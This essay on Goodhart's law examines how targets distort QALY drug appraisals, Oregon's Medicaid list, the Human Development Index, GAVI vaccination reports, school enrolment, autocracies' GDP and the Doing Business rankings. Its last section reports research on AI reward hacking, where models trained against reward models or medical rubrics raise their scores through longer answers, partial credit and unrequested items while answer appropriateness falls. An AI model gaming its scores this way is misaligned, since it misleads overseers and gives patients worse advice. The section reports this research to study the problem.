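The defence that companies sponsor better drugs is harder to sustain for statins, which lower cholesterol. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?* reports that every company-sponsored study concluded that the sponsor's statin was good value compared with the alternatives, including competing statins. Two companies can't both be right that their own drug is better value than the other's, unless they studied different patients or prices changed between the studies, so the claim that companies sponsor better drugs can't explain such a contradiction.

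A better test would compare a manufacturer's model with an appraisal body's own analysis of the same drug for the same patients, so that any difference would come from the modelling. According to the statin review, its results agree with earlier research on the analyses that manufacturers submit to appraisal agencies. That suggests the pattern extends beyond journals, but agreement in direction doesn't establish how large the exaggeration is or how much of it remains after a committee reviews the analysis.

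The evidence of gaming is therefore much weaker than it is for test scores, which the Chicago schools could check with a supervised retest. Researchers cannot check a QALY gain this way because they never observe how long the same patients would have lived without the drug. They could at least check the survival forecasts by following trial patients for longer. Until they do so for many drugs, the sponsorship studies are good evidence of a difference in published results but only suggestive evidence that companies skew their models to produce it.

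### Oregon's first list

A QALY calculation can also go wrong when nobody is trying to exploit it. In 1989 the US state of Oregon set out to extend Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes, to about 118,000 more people. To afford this, it planned to rank health services by importance and pay only for those above a cutoff set by the budget. The ranking was assigned to an eleven-member commission of doctors, other professionals and members of the public.

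The Oregon Health Services Commission asked hundreds of specialists what usually happened to patients with each condition, with and without treatment. It took its weights from a telephone survey of 1,001 residents, who rated symptoms and limitations on a scale from 0 to 100. It then ranked each pairing of a condition and a treatment by the ratio of its cost to its benefit. The commission's *Prioritization of Health Services* (1991) calls the components of this ratio "deceptively simple".

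The commissioners rejected the result. Baron and Ubel report that dental caps ranked about level with surgery for appendicitis and ectopic pregnancy, both of which can kill. DiPrete and Coffman (2007), in *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon*, say that treatment for teeth pushed out of line by thumb-sucking ranked above treatments for very serious conditions. According to The American Prospect's *Unhealthy Rations* (1991), thumb-sucking and acute headaches ranked well above cystic fibrosis, care for AIDS patients was at the very bottom, and childhood immunizations were missing.

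Ranking treatments by cost per QALY can conflict with most people's priorities, partly because of the arithmetic. In an example from Baron and Ubel, one treatment costs $100 and adds 0.01 QALYs, while another costs $10,000 and adds 1 QALY. Both cost $10,000 per QALY, so they rank equally. With $10,000, the state could give 100 people 0.01 QALYs each or one person a full QALY. Most people would rank the second treatment higher.

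The weights probably made the problem worse. The commission had adapted its survey from one given to 866 San Diego residents in the 1970s. On the San Diego scale, one item covering crooked teeth, earache and a stuffy nose took 0.17 off the value of each year of life. Straightening teeth that would otherwise stay crooked for 40 years would then be worth 6.8 QALYs. Oregon collected its own weights, but a similar error in them would raise the ranking of any cheap, lasting remedy for a minor complaint.

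David Hadorn, a doctor who advised the commission, thought that better data would not have fixed the list. In Baron and Ubel's summary, he argued that cost-effectiveness itself fails to capture what people want because it ignores the rule of rescue. The ethicist Albert Jonsen coined that term in 1986 for the sense that we must save an identifiable person who is about to die, whatever the cost. *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue* cites the reordering of Oregon's list as confirmation that health officials can't ignore this feeling. Others blamed technical flaws and measurement error. Hadorn was not neutral, since the commission had reviewed his own scheme for classifying treatments before it chose a formula, but his explanation fits the appendicitis and ectopic pregnancy cases well.

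Baron and Ubel suggested that the public's reaction may have come from error. They asked 70 people on the internet to rate the benefit of 16 treatments, taking account of cost, and then showed each person a ranking based on their own ratings. Forty-seven wanted to change the ranking, and they tended to move expensive treatments up. They seem to have considered cost while rating the treatments but largely ignored it while looking at the ranking. If the commissioners did the same, some of their objections were mistakes. However, the correlation between a treatment's cost and people's wish to move it up was only 0.11, so this can hardly explain the whole reaction.

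The ranking went wrong because its objective was misspecified, with missing items and wrong weights. Immunizations, for example, don't treat a diagnosis, so the commission could not collect comparable data on prevention. Nobody had gamed the ranking. The specialists had some reason to speak well of their own treatments, but the commissioners did not complain about this, and the state had not yet attached any money to the list. The commission found the errors before anyone lost treatment because its members compared the ranking with what they already believed about medicine.

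In its second attempt, the commission first ranked 17 broad categories of services, largely by public values. Treatment that prevented death and brought full recovery came first, and treatment that made little or no difference came last. The commission then ranked the services within each category by their benefit and moved some by hand. *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences* concludes that the calculated benefit had little influence on the order. The new list avoided the absurdities of the first but relied heavily on the judgement of eleven people.

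### Whether QALYs undervalue disabled people's lives

The federal government's lawyers thought the second list conflicted with the Americans with Disabilities Act. The survey had asked the public how bad various limitations were, and the answers might reflect prejudice against people who lived with them. According to DiPrete and Coffman, the government made the commission remove the survey results and told it to use only two objective factors, cost and whether a treatment prevented death. The commissioners denied any bias but complied. They then had to rely even more on their own judgement, where prejudice would be harder to detect than in a published table of weights.

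The objection would remain even if the survey answers were free of prejudice. Suppose a treatment costs £300,000 per patient and adds ten years of life. For patients otherwise in full health, it adds 10 QALYs, at £30,000 per QALY. For patients with a permanent disability weighted at 0.6, the same ten years count as 6 QALYs, at £50,000 per QALY. Under NICE's standard range, the first group might get the treatment and the second would not, although both groups stand to lose ten years and may value them equally. The San Diego weights took 0.101 off each year for wearing glasses, so saving the life of someone with glasses would count for a tenth less than saving someone with perfect sight.

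Defenders of QALYs answer that if an appraisal body gave life with the disability a weight of 1, a drug that prevented the disability for ten years would earn nothing for doing so, instead of 4 QALYs. Disabled people would then lose the case for treatments they want. Appraisal bodies also normally judge a drug for everyone with a given condition, so a wheelchair user with pneumonia gets the same antibiotic as anyone else. But this doesn't protect patients whose disease itself disables them. A drug that extends life with cystic fibrosis, for example, adds years that already carry a lower weight.

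DHSC's *Changes to NICE regulations*, the consultation document on the threshold, argues that a standard threshold secures consistent access to medicines regardless of who benefits. A standard threshold sets the same price per QALY for everybody, but it doesn't address the objection that a year of life counts as fewer QALYs for some people than for others.

An appraisal body could count every added year as 1 and use the weights only for improvements in health. Both groups in the example would then gain 10 QALYs, and a drug that prevented the disability would still count for 4. But an added year of unconsciousness would count as much as an added year of good health, and many patients do not value the two equally.

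NICE has instead relaxed the threshold for certain patients. *Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation* describes how public opposition to strict QALY counting led NICE to introduce a premium in 2009 for drugs that extended the lives of people expected to die soon. NICE now allows higher prices for the most severe diseases, and for ultra-rare ones it uses a threshold of £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY. It is also preparing new health weights, which will change the number of QALYs credited to drugs without changing any patient's health.

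A severity weight is a simple way to build such a preference into the calculation. If the body multiplied severely ill patients' gains by 1.2, the example drug's true gain of 0.8 would count as 0.96, and its cost would drop from £37,500 per QALY to £31,250 per weighted QALY, back within the current range. The weight helps patients whom plain QALY counting may treat unfairly, including some disabled people, but it does not correct the lower weight on their added years. It also takes money from the treatment of other patients who could have gained more health, and gives manufacturers a new reason to present a disease as severe. Respondents to the government's consultation complained of a "cliff edge" between the standard threshold and the one for ultra-rare diseases. A company whose drug was close to that edge could gain far more by having the disease count as ultra-rare than by improving the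 drug.

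## National indices of development and well-being

Composite indices combine several indicators into one score so that governments, donors and newspapers can compare countries, roughly as the QALY is used to compare medical treatments.

The best-known national index of development is the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published since 1990. Its components, a long and healthy life, knowledge, and a decent standard of living, resemble a short objective list. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) explain the calculation, using Benin's 2023 figures as an example.

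| Dimension | Indicator | Bottom of scale | Top of scale | Benin | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Life expectancy at birth | 20 years | 85 years | 60.8 | 0.628 |
| Knowledge | Expected years of schooling | 0 | 18 | 10.4 | 0.578 |
| Knowledge | Mean years of schooling among adults | 0 | 15 | 3.2 | 0.213 |
| Standard of living | National income per person | $100 | $75,000 | $3,806 | 0.550 |

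Each score is the distance from the bottom of the scale divided by the length of the scale. For income, UNDP uses logarithms, because an extra dollar does less for people who already have many. The two schooling scores average 0.396, and the HDI is the geometric mean of the three dimensions:

(0.628 × 0.396 × 0.550)^(1/3) = 0.515.

A geometric mean penalizes uneven scores. A country with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 gets 0.62, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.70.

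The HDI's two schooling indicators measure years of schooling, not how much people learn. Expected years of schooling is the number of years that a child starting school now would receive if current enrolment rates continued. If Benin enrolled enough children to raise that figure from 10.4 to 12.4, its HDI would rise from 0.515 to 0.538, even if the children learned nothing in the extra two years. To get the same increase without changing schooling, Benin would have to raise life expectancy by 5.7 years or income per person by about two-thirds.

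The extra enrolment would be real, and no official would have to lie, but the higher index would not mean that people had learned more.

### What a year of life is worth in the index

Any index that combines health with income implies a rate of exchange between them. Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, worked out this rate by asking how much extra income would keep a country's HDI constant if its people lived a year less. With income y and life expectancy L, the 2025 formula makes a small change in life expectancy worth, per year,

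y × ln(y/100) / (L − 20).

For Benin this comes to about $340 per person, or 9 per cent of average income. For a country with an income of $60,000 and a life expectancy of 82, it is about $6,200, or 10 per cent.

Ravallion calculated that in the 2010 Human Development Index, the first to use the geometric mean, an extra year of life expectancy in Zimbabwe raised the score as much as an extra 51 cents of average annual income. So a policy that raised average income by 52 cents a year while shortening lives by a year would have counted as progress in human development. By the same measure, a year of life in the richest countries was worth about $9,000, over 17,000 times as much, although average income was only 460 times as high.

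The Zimbabwean figure was so low because the country's income was very close to the bottom of the scale, which put its income score close to zero. A few extra cents therefore raised the score by a large proportion, and a geometric mean depends on proportional changes. UNDP had adopted the geometric mean so that a good score on one dimension could no longer fully offset a bad score on another. The change also reduced the value of living longer in all but eight of 169 countries. Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, adds that the new index valued extra schooling at many times its economic return.

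Francisco Rodriguez defended the HDI for UNDP. According to Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, Rodriguez argued that these trade-offs were irrelevant to the index and that it was even incorrect to calculate them. Ravallion replied that Rodriguez had also criticized the old index for its trade-offs, which made little sense if they were irrelevant.

Who is right depends on how people use the index. A reader who only wants to know roughly how Benin compares with Ghana can ignore the rate at which the HDI trades health against income, but for a government that set out to maximize the HDI, that rate would determine when to give up health for income. Repairing the index also has a drawback. *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* agrees that Ravallion's preferred kind of index has more sensible trade-offs, but finds that the HDI ranks countries more sensibly.

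Ravallion showed what the Human Development Index (HDI) formula would reward, but he didn't show that any government had shortened its citizens' lives to raise its ranking. The HDI attracts publicity and has some influence on policy, but the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) doesn't pay countries for a higher score. Stronger evidence about how governments respond comes from single statistics that did bring in money.

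### Vaccinations that surveys could not find

GAVI, an international alliance founded in 2000 to get vaccines to children in poor countries, offered governments $20 for each additional child they vaccinated against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis. Governments reported the number of vaccinated children themselves.

Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives*, used household surveys to check official vaccination coverage in 193 countries from 1986 to 2006. They found that the gap between official and survey figures widened when a country joined GAVI's payment scheme, after allowing for lasting differences between countries and for changes that affected all countries in a given year. The 51 countries in the scheme reported 13.9 million additional vaccinated children, but the survey-based estimate was 7.4 million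 (uncertainty range 5.7 to 9.2 million). GAVI paid $290 million, when the survey figures would have justified about $150 million.

Individual countries' reporting errors differed widely from the average. *Global childhood immunization coverage growing at only half the officially reported rate* (2008), a press release from the University of Washington, the researchers' own institution, reports that six countries overstated their additional vaccinations fourfold, ten overstated them more than twofold, and eight understated them. In Niger and Mali, official coverage was close to 100 per cent, while survey estimates were closer to 50.

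Much of the error in official figures predated the $20 payments. When GAVI began, those figures already put global vaccination coverage at 81 per cent, against 69 per cent in the surveys. Earlier vaccination campaigns with their own targets may have caused some of that gap. But the gap widened after a country joined GAVI, which points to Goodhart's law.

Responsibility is harder to assign. Lim said the team did not know exactly why the gap was so large, but mentioned poor records in health centres and pressure on health workers to meet their supervisors' targets. GAVI had commissioned its own audits between 2001 and 2005, and according to *Estimation of Ethiopia's immunization coverage*, in 20 of 47 countries the auditors could find no record at health facilities for at least a fifth of the reported doses. A record may be missing because someone invented the vaccination, lost the form or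 counted the dose twice.

### More children vaccinated all the same

The programme may still have succeeded despite the false figures. Even by the survey figures, 7.4 million more children got their vaccinations, though some would have done so without GAVI.

In *Has Gavi lived up to its promise?*, Jaupart, Dipple and Dercon (2019) estimated the effect of Gavi's support by comparing 51 countries poor enough to qualify for it with 37 somewhat richer ones that never did, from 1995 to 2016. Support raised coverage of the rewarded vaccine by 12 percentage points on their main estimate, and by about 7 points when they allowed for more differences between countries. Deaths among children under five fell by 12 per 1,000 births.

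The coverage estimates are somewhat suspect because they rely on figures from the World Health Organization and UNICEF, which Lim and colleagues had found were also higher than the survey results. The fall in deaths is better evidence, since clinics can't prevent deaths by exaggerating how many children they vaccinate. But the richer countries are an imperfect comparison group, and an earlier study that looked only at countries close to the income limit found mostly no significant effect on coverage. Jaupart and colleagues argue that this study included too few countries to detect one.

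They also estimated the effect of everything the alliance did, including supplying vaccines and strengthening health services. The payment per reported child was a small part of that, so the fall in deaths cannot show that the payment worked.

### Pupils who exist on paper

Sandefur and Glassman (2015), in *The Political Economy of Bad Data*, found two kinds of misreporting in African statistics. Governments mislead donors, as with vaccination figures, and schools and clinics mislead their own governments.

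Schools may overstate enrolment when they receive a grant for each pupil. When parents paid fees, a headteacher gained nothing from adding a name to the register. Many African governments then abolished fees and paid schools according to enrolment. *Why African Stats Are Often Wrong*, a Center for Global Development summary of the research, reports a comparison of school records with 46 household surveys in 21 countries. On average, enrolment grew 3.1 percentage points more in the school records than in the surveys, which made the growth look about a third larger than it was. The gap between the two sources was 2.4 points before countries abolished fees and grew by roughly 10 points afterwards. The researchers found no such bias outside Africa.

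Kenya abolished school fees in 2003, but Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2011) found in *Why Did Abolishing Fees Not Increase Public School Enrollment in Kenya?* that this did not increase the net enrolment rate at public schools. Poorer children enrolled, while some better-off families moved to private schools. A minister who relied on the schools' own reports could easily have missed this.

The change in funding is a plausible cause of the discrepancy, but other things probably changed too. A rush of new pupils could also make schools' records less accurate. Careless counting should produce errors in both directions, though, and these errors mostly favoured the schools.

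### Economic growth seen from space

Donors can send surveyors to count vaccinated children, but nobody can survey a whole economy independently of its government. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) uses satellite records of night-time light to check reported GDP growth, because light increases with economic activity and is hard for a finance ministry to fake.

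Light is too crude a measure to show what any one country's growth should have been, so Martinez compared democracies with autocracies. If, to use invented figures, a 10 per cent increase in light goes with reported growth of 3 per cent in democracies but 4 per cent in autocracies, then either the two kinds of economy turn activity into light differently or the autocracies exaggerate. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the research, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Growth Estimates?*, he used data on 184 countries from 1992 to 2013 and estimated that autocracies overstate annual growth by about 35 per cent, so that a true rate of 2 per cent would be reported as 2.7 per cent.

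Differences in economic structure and level of development did not explain the discrepancy, which was larger where governments had more reason to exaggerate or faced fewer constraints. In the Harris School of Public Policy's *Q&A*, Martinez adds that autocracies avoid inflating figures that outsiders can verify, such as foreign trade, and that the excess is concentrated in public investment and government consumption. A technical difference in how economies use light would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

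The 35 per cent figure is relative to democracies, which may also exaggerate their growth. Ho Fai Chan and co-authors, who also used night-time lights, found that support for the government in democracies tends to rise after growth is overstated.

These statistics stand at different distances from anyone's welfare:

| Reported figure | Connection with welfare | What exaggeration could bring | Estimated inflation |
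|---|---|---|---|
| Children vaccinated | A direct means to health, but not part of the HDI | $20 per child | 13.9 million reported, 7.4 million in surveys |
| Children enrolled | A means to knowledge if schools teach well; related to the HDI's expected years of schooling | A grant per pupil | A gap that grew by about 10 percentage points |
| Economic growth | A means to most other goods; enters the HDI through national income | Prestige and political support | About 35 per cent in autocracies |

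Inflated growth figures would distort the HDI only slightly. A country that actually grew by 2 per cent a year for 21 years but reported 2.7 per cent would by then overstate its income by about 15 per cent. Because the index uses the logarithm of income, this would raise the HDI of a country in Benin's position only from 0.515 to about 0.522. Padding enrolment figures would raise it more, unless UNDP caught the padding with the household surveys it uses alongside official education statistics.

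### Doing Business

In those cases, the people who supplied the figure gained from a better one. In the World Bank's *Doing Business* report, however, the Bank's own staff altered the data. The report ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company, using measures such as the time it took to register one or comply with tax rules. The ranking did not measure welfare, and a country could rise in it by dropping a rule that protected people.

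The Bank hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out how the data had changed. Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021) reviewed 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen current and former staff for *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*.

China had ranked 78th in the 2017 edition. While the Bank was negotiating with its member countries for more capital, Chinese officials complained repeatedly that the ranking did not reflect their reforms. The draft of the 2018 edition put China 85th, because its score had improved less than those of countries ranked near it.

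According to the investigators, aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked staff to test adding Hong Kong's data to China's, which would have raised China to 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, ruled this out for political reasons and asked for another solution. Staff tried using only the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's results, but the same rule would have lifted other countries too. A small group then looked for items where there was some "reasonable question" and changed three of them, for instance by giving China more credit for a law on secured loans. This raised China's score by almost one point and put it back at 78th.

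For the 2020 edition, a draft list of the countries that had improved most put Jordan first and Saudi Arabia second. Simeon Djankov, a founder of the report and by then a director at the Bank, told staff to find a way to move Jordan down. They checked Jordan's data and found it correct, so they raised Saudi Arabia's score instead. One of the changes also altered the United Arab Emirates' data but didn't affect its rank. The investigation also covered improper changes to Azerbaijan's data.

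The people named in the findings disputed them or gave partial explanations. Georgieva, who had since become head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), said in an IMF statement (2021) that she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her role. The IMF's board reviewed the matter and kept her on, saying the evidence "did not conclusively demonstrate" that she had acted improperly (Kurtenbach, 2021, *IMF backs Kristalina Georgieva after report she had ranking data manipulated*). Djankov told the investigators that he did not remember an email in which he approved the Chinese changes, and that two other officials had pushed to change the Saudi data. Kim told them that he had encouraged Chinese officials to improve their ranking through reform, as he did with every country that complained. He did not respond to a request for comment from Fox Business (*World Bank cancels flagship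 'doing business' report after investigation*).

The dispute is about who was responsible. The Bank's own earlier reviews had established that the data were irregular, and the Bank stopped publishing the report.

Two features of the case could recur in an index of welfare. Countries in the middle of a ranking often have similar scores, so China gained seven places from a change of less than one point. A composite index also depends on many judgements about what to count and how, and someone who wants a particular result can look for the judgements that are easiest to defend. The HDI offers less scope for this because it has only four indicators, and UNDP takes most of the data from other bodies. An index with dozens of items and some expert scoring would offer more. Nobody has shown that the false rankings made anyone in China or Jordan worse off, so the case is not evidence of harm to welfare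 itself.

### A government that had to maximize happiness

A government could avoid choosing weights for health, schooling and income by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives and trying to raise the average. The economist Bruno Frey and his co-authors have objected that a government required to maximize such an index would manipulate it. It could reword the question or change when and whom it asked. Citizens who knew that their answers affected policy would also have a reason to misreport their feelings.

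The record of vaccination and growth figures supports the first part of this objection. It also suggests a remedy, because Lim and colleagues detected the false figures using surveys that the reporting governments did not control. An independent body could also run a happiness survey. Respondents could still slant their answers, although one person among thousands has little to gain by doing so.

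Even if everyone is honest, the answer to a single well-being question may not reflect everything people care about in the right proportions. Economists Dan Benjamin, Kristen Cooper, Ori Heffetz and Miles Kimball have this doubt about the proposal by Paul Frijters, Andrew Clark, Christian Krekel and Richard Layard to make well-being the goal of government, though they want governments to collect well-being surveys routinely. Supply Side Liberal's *National Well-Being Indexes and Goodhart's Law* reproduces a passage cut from their reply to the proposal. In their earlier research, people were more likely to choose an option with a higher income than to predict that it would make them happier or more satisfied.

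In a hypothetical case, people value income and company equally, but their survey answers weight income at 0.3 and company at 0.7. One policy adds 4 units of income and another adds 3 units of company.

| Policy | By people's own weights | By the survey's weights |
|---|---|---|
| 4 units of income | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 units of company | 1.5 | 2.1 |

People would choose the first policy, but a government that maximized the survey result would choose the second. This mismatch might not have mattered much before the survey became a target, because income and company may have tended to rise together. But a government with a limited budget will look for the cheapest ways to raise the survey result, so it will keep finding cases where the survey result and people's preferences favor different policies. Benjamin and colleagues worry that such a government might spend too little on education, foreign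 aid and basic income support. They write that to be certain the target could not backfire, one would have to know that the measure can never rise while overall well-being falls.

Supporters of a happiness target can reasonably reply that people often mispredict what will make them happy, so choosing the higher income may be a mistake and the survey the better guide. This assumes that satisfaction is what matters. Someone who thinks knowledge or freedom is good for people whether or not it makes them more satisfied will still want those goods in the index. The reply also doesn't address the welfare of foreigners, who don't answer the survey. GDP would also fail the standard of certainty that Benjamin and colleagues set, and they say that the traditional indicators probably overvalue income. They favour an index that combines many questions, weighted by the trade-offs people say they would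 make, but concede that it still has theoretical and practical problems.

### Bhutan and the missing test

Bhutan gives such an index a larger official role than most countries do. Its Gross National Happiness index covers nine domains, including health, education, living standards, psychological well-being, time use and cultural vitality. Despite the name, it is closer to an objective list than to a measure of mood. It counts people as happy if they have enough in about two-thirds of the weighted indicators, so someone can be cheerful and still not count as happy.

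Bhutanese officials have also screened draft policies by scoring their expected effects on happiness. A ministry that wants its project approved has a reason to score it generously. The national survey comes years later and measures the combined effect of everything that has happened since, so it can't show whether any one score was too optimistic.

Finding no manipulation in Bhutan's figures would be reassuring only if someone stood to gain by manipulating them. A fair test would need officials whose budgets or jobs depended on the index, and a second survey, outside their control, to check it. GAVI's vaccination scheme met both conditions, since it paid governments for each child they reported vaccinated, and household surveys could be used to check the reports. If a government only publishes a well-being index, or consults it alongside other evidence, the absence of manipulation is weak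 evidence about what would happen if budgets or jobs depended on it.

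## AI systems trained or run on specified measures

AI developers can easily supply both a real reward and an independent check on it, then change the reward and rerun the whole experiment. Nobody trained any of the systems described here to maximize a full objective list. The closest experiments used checklists of what a good medical answer should contain.

### How training against a score works

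A language model assigns a probability to every answer it might give. In reinforcement learning, a developer has the model write several answers to a question, scores each one, and adjusts the model to make the higher-scoring answers more likely. Repeating this over many questions changes how the model usually answers. Best-of-n sampling is a simpler method that leaves the model unchanged. The model writes n answers, and a program keeps the one with the highest score.

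A program can check the answer to a sum, but not whether advice is good. Developers therefore often ask people to compare pairs of answers, then train a separate model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. The reward model's score becomes the training target, as a proxy for what people actually want.

### A score that rises and then falls

The standard experiment on this kind of target comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which used models far weaker than today's. They aimed to measure how performance on the real goal changes as a language model is pushed harder towards a reward model's score. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in sufficient numbers, so they used a separate large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of human judges and treated its score, which they called the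 gold score, as the truth.

The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels, and then optimized language models to raise the smaller models' scores. Those scores kept rising, but the gold model's score rose at first and then fell.

They measured optimization pressure by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. Two formulas fitted the gold score well:

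best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly it declines later. For best-of-n sampling, the score peaks at d = α/(2β). The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25, and sets the original model's gold score at zero.

| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance from the original model (d) | Gold score |
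|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these values, choosing the best of 60,000 answers gives a worse result than choosing the best of 10. Gao and colleagues arrived at the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to 60,000, where it successfully predicted the results.

Larger reward models and more labeled comparisons raised the gold score that optimization could reach. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, a reward model learned almost nothing. A larger language model gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from its original answers. Penalizing this distance, a common precaution, worked no better in this setting than stopping optimization early.

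Gao and colleagues attributed the decline mainly to extremal failure. Optimization produces answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, and patterns the model learned from that data, such as longer answers being better, stop holding. Ordinary noise cannot explain the decline. If the small reward model's score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed error, the gold score would keep rising, as in the theoretical results on light tails.

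The gold scorer was itself a model, so the experiment measured the gap between two models' scores, not any further gap between the gold score and what people want. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a scorer deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

### What later work changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. It used how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers as a stand-in for their true quality. Correcting for answer length did not prevent this rate from declining and may have made the decline worse. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes the same problem in all the main training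 methods. An AI system is usually said to be reward hacking when it gains a high score by means its designers did not intend.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how much more human data would help. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proposed one. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The best gold score that a reward model could deliver grew roughly with √(log M).

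That is extremely slow growth. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), doubling the gain possible with 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted almost as well, and under that rule a million would be enough. For the larger reward models, √(log M) fitted better.

Aouad and colleagues also derived how much divergence a developer should allow. It should grow only in line with log M, because beyond that the comparisons contain no more information to exploit. Their theory assumes normally distributed rewards. They tested it by selecting and reweighting existing answers, but not yet with human preferences or by training a language model.

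### Medical checklists as rewards

In 2025 OpenAI published HealthBench, a test of how well language models answer medical questions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries worked on its 5,000 scenarios, which have about 48,000 marking criteria. OpenAI found that GPT-4.1, which marks the answers, agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with each other.

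Researchers soon began using such checklists, known as rubrics, to train models as well as test them. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) trained models on 4,000 HealthBench cases and tested them on the other 1,000. Testing on separate cases helps prevent memorized answers from raising scores, but a habit that earns marks on every checklist of the same kind could still raise them.

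The reward from a rubric is usually a weighted sum. Another model, the grader, checks whether the answer meets each criterion. The reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight available, with deductions for specified faults. A reward of this kind has the same form as a welfare function that adds up separate goods, so it can fail in the same three ways: a poor indicator, a missing item or the wrong weights.

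Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the first two in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a model on medical questions with either a weak or a strong grader. As an audit, a panel of three leading AI models marked the same answers against the same criteria.

Before training, the weak grader agreed with the panel on 83 per cent of medical criteria. But at the first check during training, every member of the panel rejected 39 per cent of the new credits the model had gained from that grader, and the figure later rose to 65 per cent. Typically, the grader had given credit when the answer met only half of a two-part requirement or only implied what was required. With the strong grader, the share stayed between 15 and 21 per cent.

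A strong grader did not solve the problem of items missing from the rubric. The panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it judged with the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 per cent when it judged overall quality without the rubric. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

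About 90 per cent of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for containing something, and only 9 per cent for being correct or leaving something out. It is much easier to list the facts an answer should mention than all the ways it could mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues present this imbalance as only a plausible explanation, because they did not test the effect of changing the weights.

### Adding up the criteria

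*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested a rival explanation, that the problem comes from adding the criteria together. Under a weighted sum, an answer that fails to send a patient to hospital can make up the lost points by mentioning fluids, rest and a list of possible diagnoses. The United Nations adopted a geometric mean for its Human Development Index partly to limit how far high scores can offset low ones.

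The experiment measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's case-specific criteria, the kind of score that training was meant to raise. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians wrote and that were not used in training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. The researchers kept the training criteria the same and varied how they turned them into a reward.

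| How the medical criteria were used | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Credit only when every criterion in a group holds | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall mark for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a condition that voids it | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Training on the weighted sum raised the type of score that is published by about 5 points, while appropriateness fell by more than half and answers became four times as long. The trained model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for the case.

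The researchers could also detect the incentive before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recomputed the reward. Naming an extra item from the checklist without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, and adding a needless high-risk test did not lower it at all.

This is good evidence that summing the criteria causes part of the loss, but no way of combining them recovered more than about two-fifths of the lost appropriateness. The researchers attribute the remaining loss to their method still adding up the groups. That cannot fully explain it, because a version with a single group, and so nothing to add, ended at 36.9. Missing criteria may account for much of the rest, as Mahmoud and colleagues proposed.

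The trade-off was avoidable. A model trained without a reward, by imitating sample answers from the same dataset, scored 66.3 on appropriateness and improved on HealthBench, though it did worse than the untrained model on a medical exam. With the weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing.

One common remedy is to deduct marks for long answers. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) applies the deduction introduced by HealthBench's successor to answers of more than 2,000 characters and gives shorter ones a bonus. On the hardest HealthBench questions, KMed-31B's answers averaged about 4,100 characters and those of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol about 1,700. After the adjustment, KMed-31B scored 25.3 and Sol 41.2. Without it, they would have scored roughly 41.7 and 38.9, so the adjustment changes which model scores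 higher. A deduction makes the comparison fairer, but the shorter answers in the table were hardly more appropriate than the long ones.

### Whether doctors agree with the graders

In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues and in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, AI models graded all the answers, even where physicians had written the criteria. The falls in quality could partly reflect biases in these AI judges. Judges from different companies agreed on the direction of the change in medicine, which makes this explanation less likely, but they may share errors.

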